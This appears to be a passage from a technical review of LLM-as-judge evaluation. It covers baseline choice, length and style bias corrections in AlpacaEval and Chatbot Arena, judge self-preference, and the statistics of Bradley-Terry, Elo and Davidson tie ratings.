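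The same experiments show that a single baseline can work well when candidates differ widely. With GPT-4 Turbo judging prompts from the first version of Arena-Hard, comparing all pairs of candidates gave a Spearman correlation of 0.938 with the human ranking. Using only GPT-4-0314 as the baseline gave 0.928 with a small fraction of the comparisons. For a fixed total number of verdicts, using more prompts gave better results than comparing more pairs on each prompt.

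Agreement fell sharply for almost every method when Gao, Liu and colleagues recalculated Kendall's tau using only pairs of models with similar Chatbot Arena ratings, excluding pairs that human voters couldn't reliably separate. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, tau dropped by about 0.25 for pairs within roughly 40 rating points of each other. A 40-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 56% in direct comparisons, and detecting an edge of about that size requires more prompts than Arena-Hard has.

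Whether a baseline is middling also depends on the models under test. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that a group of strong models would need a stronger baseline. o3 was a poor choice because it was the best of the 22 models, but it could be a good choice for a newer group in which half the models beat it. A default baseline that a benchmark keeps for years will therefore move from one end of the U to the other as models improve, even if the prompts and judge stay the same.

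### The floor effect

AlpacaEval's switch from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline moved weaker models' win rates much closer to zero. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for the same models against both baselines.

Their method creates training data from web pages. One model writes an instruction that a passage could answer, and another rewrites the passage into a better answer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on this data and on several existing datasets, then compared the results. The "web text" rows below are versions of their own method. Filtering means keeping only the passages that fit their instructions well.

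| Training data | Against text-davinci-003, GPT-4 as judge | Against GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Against GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, filtered and rewritten | 91.7% | 12.1% | 12.9% |
| Web text, rewritten | 90.5% | 12.7% | 15.3% |
| ShareGPT | 88.6% | 11.6% | 9.8% |
| ClueWeb, filtered | 88.2% | 11.9% | 10.3% |
| Web text, filtered | 87.4% | 11.9% | 9.6% |
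| Open Orca | 87.3% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 86.2% | 11.5% | 8.6% |

These seven models span 5.6 points against text-davinci-003 but only 1.2 points in the middle column. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 12% is about one point, so the middle column barely separates them. (Two other datasets, Evol-Instruct and Self-instruct, scored lower, at 9.5% and 7.1%.) Nguyen and colleagues left the results against GPT-4 Turbo out of their main text because the gaps between scores weren't significant enough.

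The strong baseline explains only part of this crowding. Win rates of 12% and 88% are equally far from 50%, and the Bradley-Terry curve is equally flat at both points, so replacing the baseline should have left the models about as far apart as before. It did when Claude 3 Opus judged the same answers against the same baseline, with win rates spanning 6.7 points. Most of the extra crowding must therefore come from using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 Turbo was comparing its own answers with those of weaker models, and AlpacaEval 2.0's graded preferences can raise the lowest scores in much the same way as judge error.

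Both baselines were nonetheless poor choices for telling these models apart, because the models beat one almost nine times in ten and lost to the other about as often. The stronger baseline does prevent a misleading headline, since few readers would take a 12% win rate as a sign of success. But it hides differences between the training datasets about as much as the weaker one does. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the seven models' win rates, as judged by Claude, would have spanned about 16 points against an evenly matched baseline, instead of 6.7.

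## Length, style and the judge's kinship with the baseline

A baseline can lose comparisons for reasons that have little to do with the content of its answers. If a judge tends to pick the longer answer, or the one with bullet points and bold type, a baseline that writes short, plain paragraphs gives an advantage to every candidate that writes more or formats more heavily. This raises win rates much as a weaker baseline does. But the advantage depends on how much more each candidate writes, so it can also change the candidates' ranking.

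### How often judges pick the longer answer

AlpacaEval measured this preference on about 650 instructions, each with four human verdicts. When one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, people chose the longer one 64% of the time and the GPT-4 judge 68%. When only one answer contained a list, people chose that answer 61% of the time and GPT-4 69%.

The maintainers also tested a rule that always picks the longer answer. It agreed with the human majority 62.2% of the time. A single human annotator agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time, so length alone predicted the majority verdict almost as well as another person did. But across nine models, the rule's ranking had a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking, compared with 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge.

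Longer answers are often more complete, so these figures don't prove that people like length for its own sake. The maintainers also suspect that their paid annotators favoured style over accuracy more than ordinary users would. If the whole 64% did reflect a taste for length, being noticeably longer would add 0.58 to an answer's log-odds of winning. A candidate that would win 70% of comparisons at equal length would then win 81% against a baseline whose answers were always noticeably shorter.

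Dubois and colleagues provide more direct evidence by changing the length of one model's answers. They told GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2.0's baseline, either to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible. Against the model's ordinary answers, the concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%.

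On the same verdicts, ordinary GPT-4 Turbo would score 77.1% if the concise version were the baseline and 35.7% if the detailed version were. One sentence in the baseline's prompt can therefore move a candidate's win rate by more than 40 points.

Length also affects comparisons with a starting model, since preference training often makes answers longer. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, correcting for length cut DPO's lead over its starting model, measured in log-odds, by more than half.

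### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

That correction comes from Dubois and colleagues, who estimate what a candidate's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with three terms that add up to the log-odds of a win:

log-odds = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x.

The first term is the difference in strength between the candidate m and the baseline b, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The third term adjusts for the instruction x, where γ_x is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline and the ψ values are how much that difficulty matters for each model. This adjustment is needed because a baseline may be much better at coding, for example, than at other tasks.

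The middle term represents length. For each instruction, d is the length of the candidate's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh squeezes d/σ into the range from −1 to 1, so the effect of extra length levels off quickly. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets a value of 0.76, one two standard deviations longer gets 0.96, and one three longer gets 0.995. The coefficient φ measures how much length helps this candidate against this baseline.

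The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each instruction from the verdicts on all the models together.
2. Fit the remaining terms separately for each candidate, so that adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change older scores.
3. Set the length term to zero, recalculate the win probability for each instruction and take the average.

In an invented example, a candidate is slightly weaker than the baseline, with a strength difference of −0.2. Its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its φ is 0.8, and the instruction term is set to zero for simplicity. The length term adds 0.61, giving log-odds of 0.41 and a raw win rate of 60%. Removing the length term leaves log-odds of −0.2 and a length-controlled win rate of 45%.

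The result still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping candidate and baseline turns a score of 60% into 40%. Dividing a win rate by a measure of length would usually break both properties.

### Does the correction work?

The researchers repeated the test with concise and detailed prompts on several other models. The table shows each model's win rate against ordinary GPT-4 Turbo.

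| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
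| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |

The correction shrinks GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41.4 points to 9.7 and almost eliminates Mixtral's. But GPT-4-0613 still gains 12.2 points from the detailed prompt, compared with 13.8 before the correction. In log-odds, about 60% of the original effect remains for GPT-4-0613 and Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining effect may be legitimate, because a detailed answer can be more useful, but the test can't separate real improvement from length bias that the correction didn't remove.

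Correcting for length also raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement could be due to chance. Chatbot Arena's voters may like long answers too. If so, the higher correlation after the correction suggests that the GPT-4 Turbo judge favored them more than the voters did.

The corrected leaderboard also shows that a long baseline can lower candidates' win rates. Answers from the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 2,049 characters, while GPT-4-0613's averaged 1,140. The correction raised GPT-4-0613's win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. The original GPT-4 had fallen from 95.3% to 23.6% when AlpacaEval changed baselines, and the correction raised it to 38.1%, so the new baseline's length explains a modest part of that fall. A Mistral model that the company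 Snorkel trained on preferences, with answers averaging 2,616 characters, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0% after the correction.

### Length that carries real content

A longer answer may be better because it contains more, in which case setting the length term to zero removes part of the quality that an evaluator wants to measure. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that found longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. But the same review describes evidence that GPT-4 judges prefer long answers even when the answers are wrong, and that verbose answers are often less accurate.

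*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests useful length and padding separately. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, all five judges usually chose the complete answer, with accuracies of 88% to 100%. When the extra length was filler, three judges still favoured the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o tended to penalize it. A correction based on character counts treats both cases the same.

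The main reply is that a training method shouldn't get credit for a gain that one sentence in the prompt could produce. GPT-4 Turbo gained 14 points over itself just by writing in more detail. Even if users like the extra detail, the gain isn't evidence of better training. The raw win rate still matters to someone choosing a model, since users will read the answers at their actual length. The corrected figure is more useful for comparing alignment methods, as long as readers remember that the correction may remove some real improvement.

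### Candidates that always write more

To separate a candidate's strength from the effect of length, the regression also needs the candidate to write more than the baseline on some prompts and less on others. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this condition, which statisticians call positivity.

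If a candidate's answers are always between two and four standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh value in the formula stays between 0.96 and 1. The length term is then almost constant, and we can estimate little more from the data than the sum of that term and the candidate's strength advantage. For example, log-odds of 1.0 could come from an advantage of 0.2 plus a length effect of 0.8, which gives a length-controlled win rate of 55%, or from the reverse, which gives 69%. The verdicts would look almost the same in both cases.

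When a gain could come from either strength or length, a safeguard in the regression tends to favour the candidate. Without the safeguard, a developer could cheat by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters, so that the regression would attribute their failure to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They therefore added a small penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%. The same penalty makes the regression attribute ambiguous gains to strength before length, so a candidate that always writes more may keep much of its length bonus.

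D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened in one of their own experiments. After they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a stronger model's answers, its own answers were 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, but its best checkpoint improved by only 2.5 points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. Their best model on MixEval-Hard gained 7.7 points there but only 5.1 points in length-controlled win rate, and its answers were 520 characters longer.

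This example is suggestive but weak, and the theoretical objection is much stronger. The 1,883 characters are an increase over the original Llama model, not over AlpacaEval's baseline, so they don't show that the lengths didn't overlap. Another of the models grew by 12,669 characters and lost 22 points after the correction, so extreme length doesn't guarantee a high score. The stronger model also appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, in which case the fine-tuned Llama was imitating both the judge and the baseline.

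D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting models for shorter or longer answers when the lengths don't overlap. Another solution is to make the texts the same length before judging them. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. In the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which the judge picked a winner. They then set each summary a target of 10% of the article's length. A program counted the words and sent back any draft that missed the target by more than a tenth, up to 100 times. The longer of these summaries won 57% of the time.

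This approach avoids guessing how a judge would have treated an answer that nobody wrote. But the judge then sees answers written to a word limit, which may differ from the answers users would normally get. It also requires a sensible target length, which is much easier to set for a summary than for a request such as "help me plan a wedding".

### Equal to this baseline's length

Even a perfect length correction depends on the baseline, because it estimates how the candidate would score if its answers were as long as the baseline's, not as long as users would like. GPT-4-0613's corrected score of 30.2% is an estimate for answers almost twice as long as it usually wrote. The extra length might have added useful detail or just repetition.

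The defence is that the formula uses only the difference in length. If the formula is correct, the candidate would get the same score whether both models wrote 500 characters or both wrote 2,000. But a model that gives excellent short answers may be poor at long ones. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models at the baseline's length is a simplification.

The correction also does nothing about a weak baseline, which inflates a length-controlled win rate just as it does a raw one.

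### Style control in Chatbot Arena

*Does style matter?*, by Chatbot Arena's maintainers at LMSYS, extends the approach from length to formatting and covers models from 2024. The Arena has no fixed baseline, since its visitors compare many different pairs of models, but a model can still gain from style if its answers are longer or more heavily formatted than those of its usual opponents.

For each comparison, the researchers counted four features in both answers: tokens, headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two counts by their sum, then put the results on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens gives a value of 0.02 before rescaling when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 20 and 40.

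These four numbers go into the Bradley-Terry regression alongside the models' strengths. The regression estimates one coefficient for each feature, shared by all the models, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. With that coefficient, one unit of extra length on the common scale turns an even contest into a 56% win rate. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

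Several well-known models changed places:

| Model | All prompts: before | All prompts: after | Hard prompts: before | Hard prompts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had ranked above or level with much larger ones, and both fell sharply after the adjustment. This makes the adjusted ranking look more plausible, but LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write longer answers and get more of them right, in which case the adjustment would take away credit it deserves.

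### Whether the corrections hold for newer models

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a newer study, casts doubt on the idea that adjusting for style reveals which models are most capable. It analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. When the regression included only formatting, one standard deviation more bold type was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into a 54% win rate. When the regression also included length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the figure for bold fell to 11%, and the figure for length was 8%.

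The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and GPT-OSS-120B fell 48. To check whether these changes were improvements, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. For 38 models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 for the ranking adjusted for formatting and 0.64 for the fully adjusted ranking. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks with enough data, though none of these differences was statistically clear.

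This doesn't contradict the rise from 0.94 to 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. In that test, the correction brought an automatic judge closer to human voters. The French study tested whether adjusted human votes track capability better than raw ones, and found no evidence that they do. Good formatting may be part of what makes an answer good, or capable models may format more. The study sensibly recommends publishing both rankings.

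The most important style features also seem to vary. *WorldPM* (2025), which trains models to predict human preferences, found that formatting mattered less than length. But in the 795 votes analyzed in *RSI Arena* (2026), the coefficients for lists (0.29) and bold (0.22) were larger than the one for length (0.17). Even after style control, a model's rating correlated at 0.72 with the length of its typical answer, down only slightly from 0.78. There were only ten models, so this could mean either that better models write more or that the adjustment missed part of the effect.

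Evidence about newer automatic judges is just as mixed. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 2,391 comparisons in the MT-Bench benchmark. For every judge, the correlation between the two responses' difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They suggest that length bias has become a much smaller problem over the past two generations of models.

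That conclusion seems too optimistic. The oldest judges in the study, Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4o from the spring of 2024, also had correlations close to zero, so the data don't show a decline over time. Zarei and colleagues used two of the same judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-OSS-120B, and found a clear preference for longer summaries, with an average correlation of about 0.25 across their four judges. Differences in the task, the instructions or the way bias was measured must explain much of the gap between the two results. Norman and colleagues caution against applying their result to other tasks and instructions.

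Some judges now prefer shorter answers. *Judging the Judges* found that Claude Sonnet 4 did, unlike most other judges in the study. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that several recent reward models penalize verbosity, apparently because their developers trained them on data meant to remove the old preference for long answers. Some even preferred concise wrong answers to correct ones. With such a judge, a wordy baseline would inflate win rates and a brief one would lower them, so an evaluator can't assume that a short baseline always helps the candidate. AlpacaEval's regression can handle this in principle, because φ can be negative.

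### When the judge and the baseline are the same model

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. If the judge favours its own answers, a bias researchers call self-preference, every other candidate's win rate falls, whereas a baseline that is weak or gives short answers raises it. Self-preference raises a candidate's win rate only when the judge is related to that candidate, for instance when GPT-4 judges GPT-4's answers against another model's.

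In a hypothetical example, a judge model wrongly picks its own answer on 10% of the prompts where that answer is worse and makes no other mistakes. If the judge model is also the baseline, a candidate that should win 60% of comparisons wins 54%, and one that should win 90% wins 81%. If the judge model is instead the candidate and should win 60%, it wins 64%.

GPT-4 scored 95.3% on the first AlpacaEval leaderboard, where it was also the judge and text-davinci-003 was the baseline. With the same 10% rate of self-preference, its deserved score would have been 94.8%. Self-preference can add very little to a score that high, because there are few losses for the judge to turn into wins.

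#### Evidence from changing the judge

Dubois and colleagues tested for self-preference by having three judges score the same models against the same baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The scores appear to be length-controlled.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus's win rate | Mistral Large's win rate | GPT-4-0613's win rate | GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
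| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges rank the models in the same order. Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large both rate GPT-4 Turbo's answers above their own, so self-preference alone does not explain the baseline's strong performance.

If GPT-4 Turbo heavily favoured its own baseline answers, the candidates should score higher with an unrelated judge. All four do with Mistral Large, but three score lower with Claude 3 Opus. Mistral Large's own score rises by 12.8 points when it is the judge, but this may not be self-preference, because GPT-3.5 Turbo gains almost exactly as much in log-odds. Mistral Large's verdicts may instead distinguish less sharply between the baseline and weaker models. GPT-4-0613 scores almost 10 points higher with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge than with Claude 3 Opus, which could reflect bias towards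 a related model.

Five of Nguyen and colleagues' seven fine-tuned Llama models scored lower with Claude 3 Opus as the judge than with GPT-4 Turbo, which is also evidence against a large bias towards the baseline. Graded preferences may explain part of the difference.

#### Evidence from a control group

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of quality. But a judge that answered a question badly may also be bad at judging other answers to it, and could pick the wrong one whoever wrote it.

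Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference. Here are some of the results on AlpacaEval's instructions.

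| Judge | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest Qwen model chose its own worse answer half the time, but it did the same with other models' worse answers, so it was probably guessing. Across all the experiments, the control group accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remaining self-preference is not always small. The larger Qwen models made fewer mistakes overall, but more of those mistakes favoured their own answers. A 12-point excess would lower a deserved 80% win rate to about 70% if the judge's own answers were the baseline.

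Roytburg and colleagues didn't test GPT-4 Turbo on these instructions, and they relied on other language models to decide which answers were worse. Their results are strong evidence that earlier studies exaggerated self-preference, but they don't give a correction for AlpacaEval 2.0.

#### Judges from the same family

A judge may also favour models from the same developer. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates this bias by comparing a judge's ratings with human ratings of the same answers. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of related models, even after an adjustment for length. Llama judges rated their own answers too harshly when assessing faithfulness to the facts. Zarei and colleagues, however, used GPT-OSS-120B both to write and to judge summaries, and found no overall self-preference compared with the other judges. In *Judging the Judges*, judges choosing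 between Gemini's and Claude's answers did not consistently favour their own model family.

AlpacaEval's maintainers consider self-preference a smaller problem than length, partly because fine-tuning a model on the judge's outputs doesn't seem to raise its win rate much. The evidence broadly supports them, since prompting for more or less detail moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 41 points, while changing the judge moved most scores by less than 10. But self-preference is easier to avoid, because an evaluator can choose a judge from a developer that made neither the candidate nor the baseline. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with another OpenAI model would stop the judge from grading its own answers, but the judge could still favor models from its own family.

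## Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings in place of a single win rate

A single baseline can be too weak, too strong, too terse or too closely related to the judge. Evaluators can rely on it less by comparing many pairs of models and estimating every model's strength from all the verdicts together. Chatbot Arena ranks models this way. These ratings solve some of the problems with win rates, but only if the models have been compared with a variety of opponents.

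### Fitting strengths to many pairs

The Bradley-Terry formula turns strengths into win probabilities. Fitting the model runs the calculation backwards: it finds the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If w_ij is the number of times model i beat model j, the fit maximizes

sum over all i and j of w_ij × ln P(i beats j).

Differentiating with respect to s_i and setting the result to zero gives a simple condition for each model:

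actual wins of i = sum over opponents j of (comparisons between i and j) × P(i beats j).

The best strengths are therefore the ones that make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. The following example uses three models and invented results.

| Pair | Comparisons | Observed win rate of the first model | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 100 | 60.0% | 59.5% |
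| Y against Z | 300 | 70.0% | 69.8% |
| X against Z | 20 | 75.0% | 77.3% |

X won 75 of its 120 comparisons and Y won 250 of its 400, so both have an overall win rate of 62.5%. But three quarters of Y's comparisons were against Z, the weakest model, while only one sixth of X's were. The Bradley-Terry fit accounts for this difference and rates X higher than Y, with strengths of 1.23 and 0.84 when Z's is set to 0. X's predicted wins are 59.5 against Y and 15.5 against Z, which add up to the 75 it won.

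One unit of strength equals 400 / ln 10 (about 174) Elo points. On the Elo scale, X is 67 points above Y and Y is 146 points above Z, so X is 213 points above Z.

The fitted rates differ slightly from the observed ones because the model has only two free strengths to match three win rates. The 20 direct comparisons between X and Z suggest a gap of 1.10, while the results against Y suggest 1.25. The fitted gap is close to 1.25 because the results against Y provide far more data. With ten models, nine free strengths must account for 45 win rates. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade of expressive power for economy. The economy allows the fit to predict the result between two models that were never compared directly.

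### Why the comparisons must connect

Such predictions require a chain of comparisons between the two models. Suppose an evaluator compares five models with one another and five others with one another, but never compares models from different groups. Adding 3 to every strength in the first group would leave every prediction about the recorded comparisons unchanged, so the data can't show which group is better.

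As Fang and colleagues explain, Ford proved in 1957 that a unique, finite solution exists only if, however one divides the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A chain of comparisons linking the models doesn't guarantee this. If one group won every comparison with the other, the fit would keep improving as the gap between their ratings grew, without limit.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) warns that estimates can also become unstable when comparisons are sparse or poorly connected. If two groups of models are linked only by one pair that met ten times, with a 6–4 result, the estimated gap between the groups has a standard error of about 112 Elo points. Thousands of extra comparisons within each group would barely reduce that error.

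Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, simulated the problem with seven models of known strength and 2,000 comparisons. The fit recovered the correct order when any two models could be compared, but misplaced four of the seven when the researchers restricted which pairs could be compared.

Software may print a ranking even when the data can't support one. Evaluators often add regularisation, a penalty on large strengths, to ensure a unique solution. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil include such a penalty for this reason in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. But if no model in one group has been compared with any model in another, a penalty on squared strengths sets each group's average strength to zero. The best model in a poor group could then get the same rating as the best model in an excellent one.

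### With one baseline, a rating is a rewritten win rate

On a leaderboard where every candidate has met only the baseline, the sum in the fitting condition has a single term. The predicted win rate must equal the observed win rate p, so

rating above the baseline = ln(p / (1 − p)), or 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)) in Elo points.

When each candidate is compared with only one baseline, its Bradley-Terry rating is just the log-odds of its win rate. The ratings put the candidates in the same order as the win rates and depend on the same baseline. Arena-Hard, for example, fits a Bradley-Terry model to its results, but it compares each candidate only with GPT-4-0314, so the fit reproduces the original win rate, apart from the extra weight on heavy defeats.

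GPT-4's 95.3% win rate on the first AlpacaEval leaderboard converts to 523 Elo points above the baseline, text-davinci-003, and Alpaca-7B's 26.5% converts to 177 points below it, so the two models are 700 points apart. Against the second leaderboard's baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, their win rates of 23.6% and 2.6% put them only 425 points apart, though the judge and the scoring had also changed. The 523 Elo points contain no information beyond the 95.3% win rate, though a reader might assume they came from a tournament with many opponents.

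Ratings add information only when candidates have been compared with each other or with several of the same opponents. Round-robin tournaments, which compare every pair, and Swiss-style tournaments, which pair models with similar records, both meet this condition.

### Perfect scores and noise near the ceiling

A candidate that wins all its comparisons has no finite rating, because the odds p / (1 − p) are infinite when the win rate p is 100%. Raising its estimated strength always makes the observed results slightly more probable.

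Regularisation produces a finite Elo gap, but a rather arbitrary one. A simple version adds half a win and half a loss to the record. This puts a candidate with 100 wins out of 100 at 921 Elo points above the baseline, and one with 500 out of 500 at 1,200. A stronger penalty would lower both figures. A lower bound is more informative. After 500 wins in 500 independent comparisons, the true win rate is at least 99.4% with 95% confidence, so the candidate is at least about 890 points above the baseline, with no upper bound.

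Ratings are also very noisy just below 100%. The table assumes 500 prompts and one baseline.

| Win rate | Elo points above baseline | Gain from one more percentage point | Standard error of win rate | Standard error of rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 7 | 2.2 points | 16 |
| 80% | 241 | 11 | 1.8 points | 19 |
| 95% | 512 | 41 | 1.0 point | 36 |
| 99% | 798 | unlimited | 0.4 points | 78 |

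As the win rate approaches 100%, its standard error shrinks, but the standard error of the rating grows. In log-odds, the rating's standard error is 1 / √(n p(1 − p)), which increases as p(1 − p) approaches zero. At a 99% win rate, the candidate has lost only five of 500 comparisons. If the judge had decided one of those five the other way, the rating would have been 39 points higher.

Converting to Elo undoes the visual compression of high win rates, which is useful, but it can't add information that the comparisons didn't contain. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) points out that closely matched pairs are informative and lopsided ones are not.

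A pool of opponents can make the estimated gap between two models more precise. Suppose the models are 800 Elo points apart. With 500 direct comparisons, the standard error of the gap is about 78 points. If the evaluator instead makes 250 comparisons between each of them and a third model halfway between, the standard error falls to 54. This requires a stronger assumption, since the estimate is right only if the two smaller gaps sum to the full gap.

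Even with a large pool, closely ranked models are hard to tell apart. Arena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, therefore publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. The spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow.

### Elo updates and the order of matches

People often call any rating on this scale an Elo rating, but Arpad Elo's system for chess is also a particular way of calculating it. It processes one match at a time. Before each match it predicts A's score from the current ratings:

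E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

After the match, Elo adds K × (S_A − E_A) to A's rating, where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and subtracts the same amount from B's. The constant K scales the size of each update.

Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches. Suppose two models start at 1400, K is 32 and each beats the other once. If A wins first, it rises to 1416 and B falls to 1384. A is now the favourite, so it loses 17.5 points when B wins the second match and finishes at 1398.5, three points behind B. If B had won first, A would have finished three points ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit would rate the models equally in both cases, because it uses only the number of times each model beat the other.

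In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this effect by generating 1,000 match results and reshuffling them. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, the ratings were stable. When it won only slightly more than half the time, a single ordering could put the worse model ahead, especially with a large K. The same happened with human verdicts on two versions of the model Dolly that split their comparisons 51 to 49. The paper recommends averaging over at least 100 orderings.

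Averaging removes the effect of match order, but ratings still adjust slowly when K is small. In one simulation, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never met C. With K set to 1, the averaged ratings put C 19 points above B, probably because A's wins lowered B's rating directly, while C's rating could fall only through its matches with B and was still falling when the data ran out. With K set to 16, the averaged ratings put B back above C.

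Chatbot Arena first used online Elo, whose ratings depend on the order of the votes. Its maintainers stabilized the ratings by averaging over 1,000 shuffles of that order, then switched to a Bradley-Terry fit. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* post on the change explains that chess needs running updates because players improve and organizers around the world must update ratings separately, whereas a leaderboard has the whole history in one place and most of its models never change. The two methods ranked the models almost identically, but the Bradley-Terry confidence intervals better reflected how many votes each model had.

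Online updates are still useful when the competitors change, for instance when a company alters a model without renaming it. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the online score never converges, which they call both its benefit and its drawback. There is little reason to use online updates for a fixed set of models and verdicts.

### A model with ties

Plain Bradley-Terry allows only wins and losses, so LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, the usual convention for win rates. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) argues that Arena's rating method doesn't properly account for ties, which make up a notable share of human verdicts.

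Roger Davidson's extension of 1970 gives ties a probability of their own. If d is the difference in strength between i and j,

P(i wins) = exp(d/2) / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν),

P(tie) = ν / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν).

The new parameter ν, estimated along with the strengths, measures how readily the judge declares a tie. When ν is 0, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. When ν is 1, two equal models tie a third of the time, and a model with an advantage of 2 wins 66.5% of the time, ties 24.5% and loses 9.0%. *Before the Action* uses this formula for its rankings.

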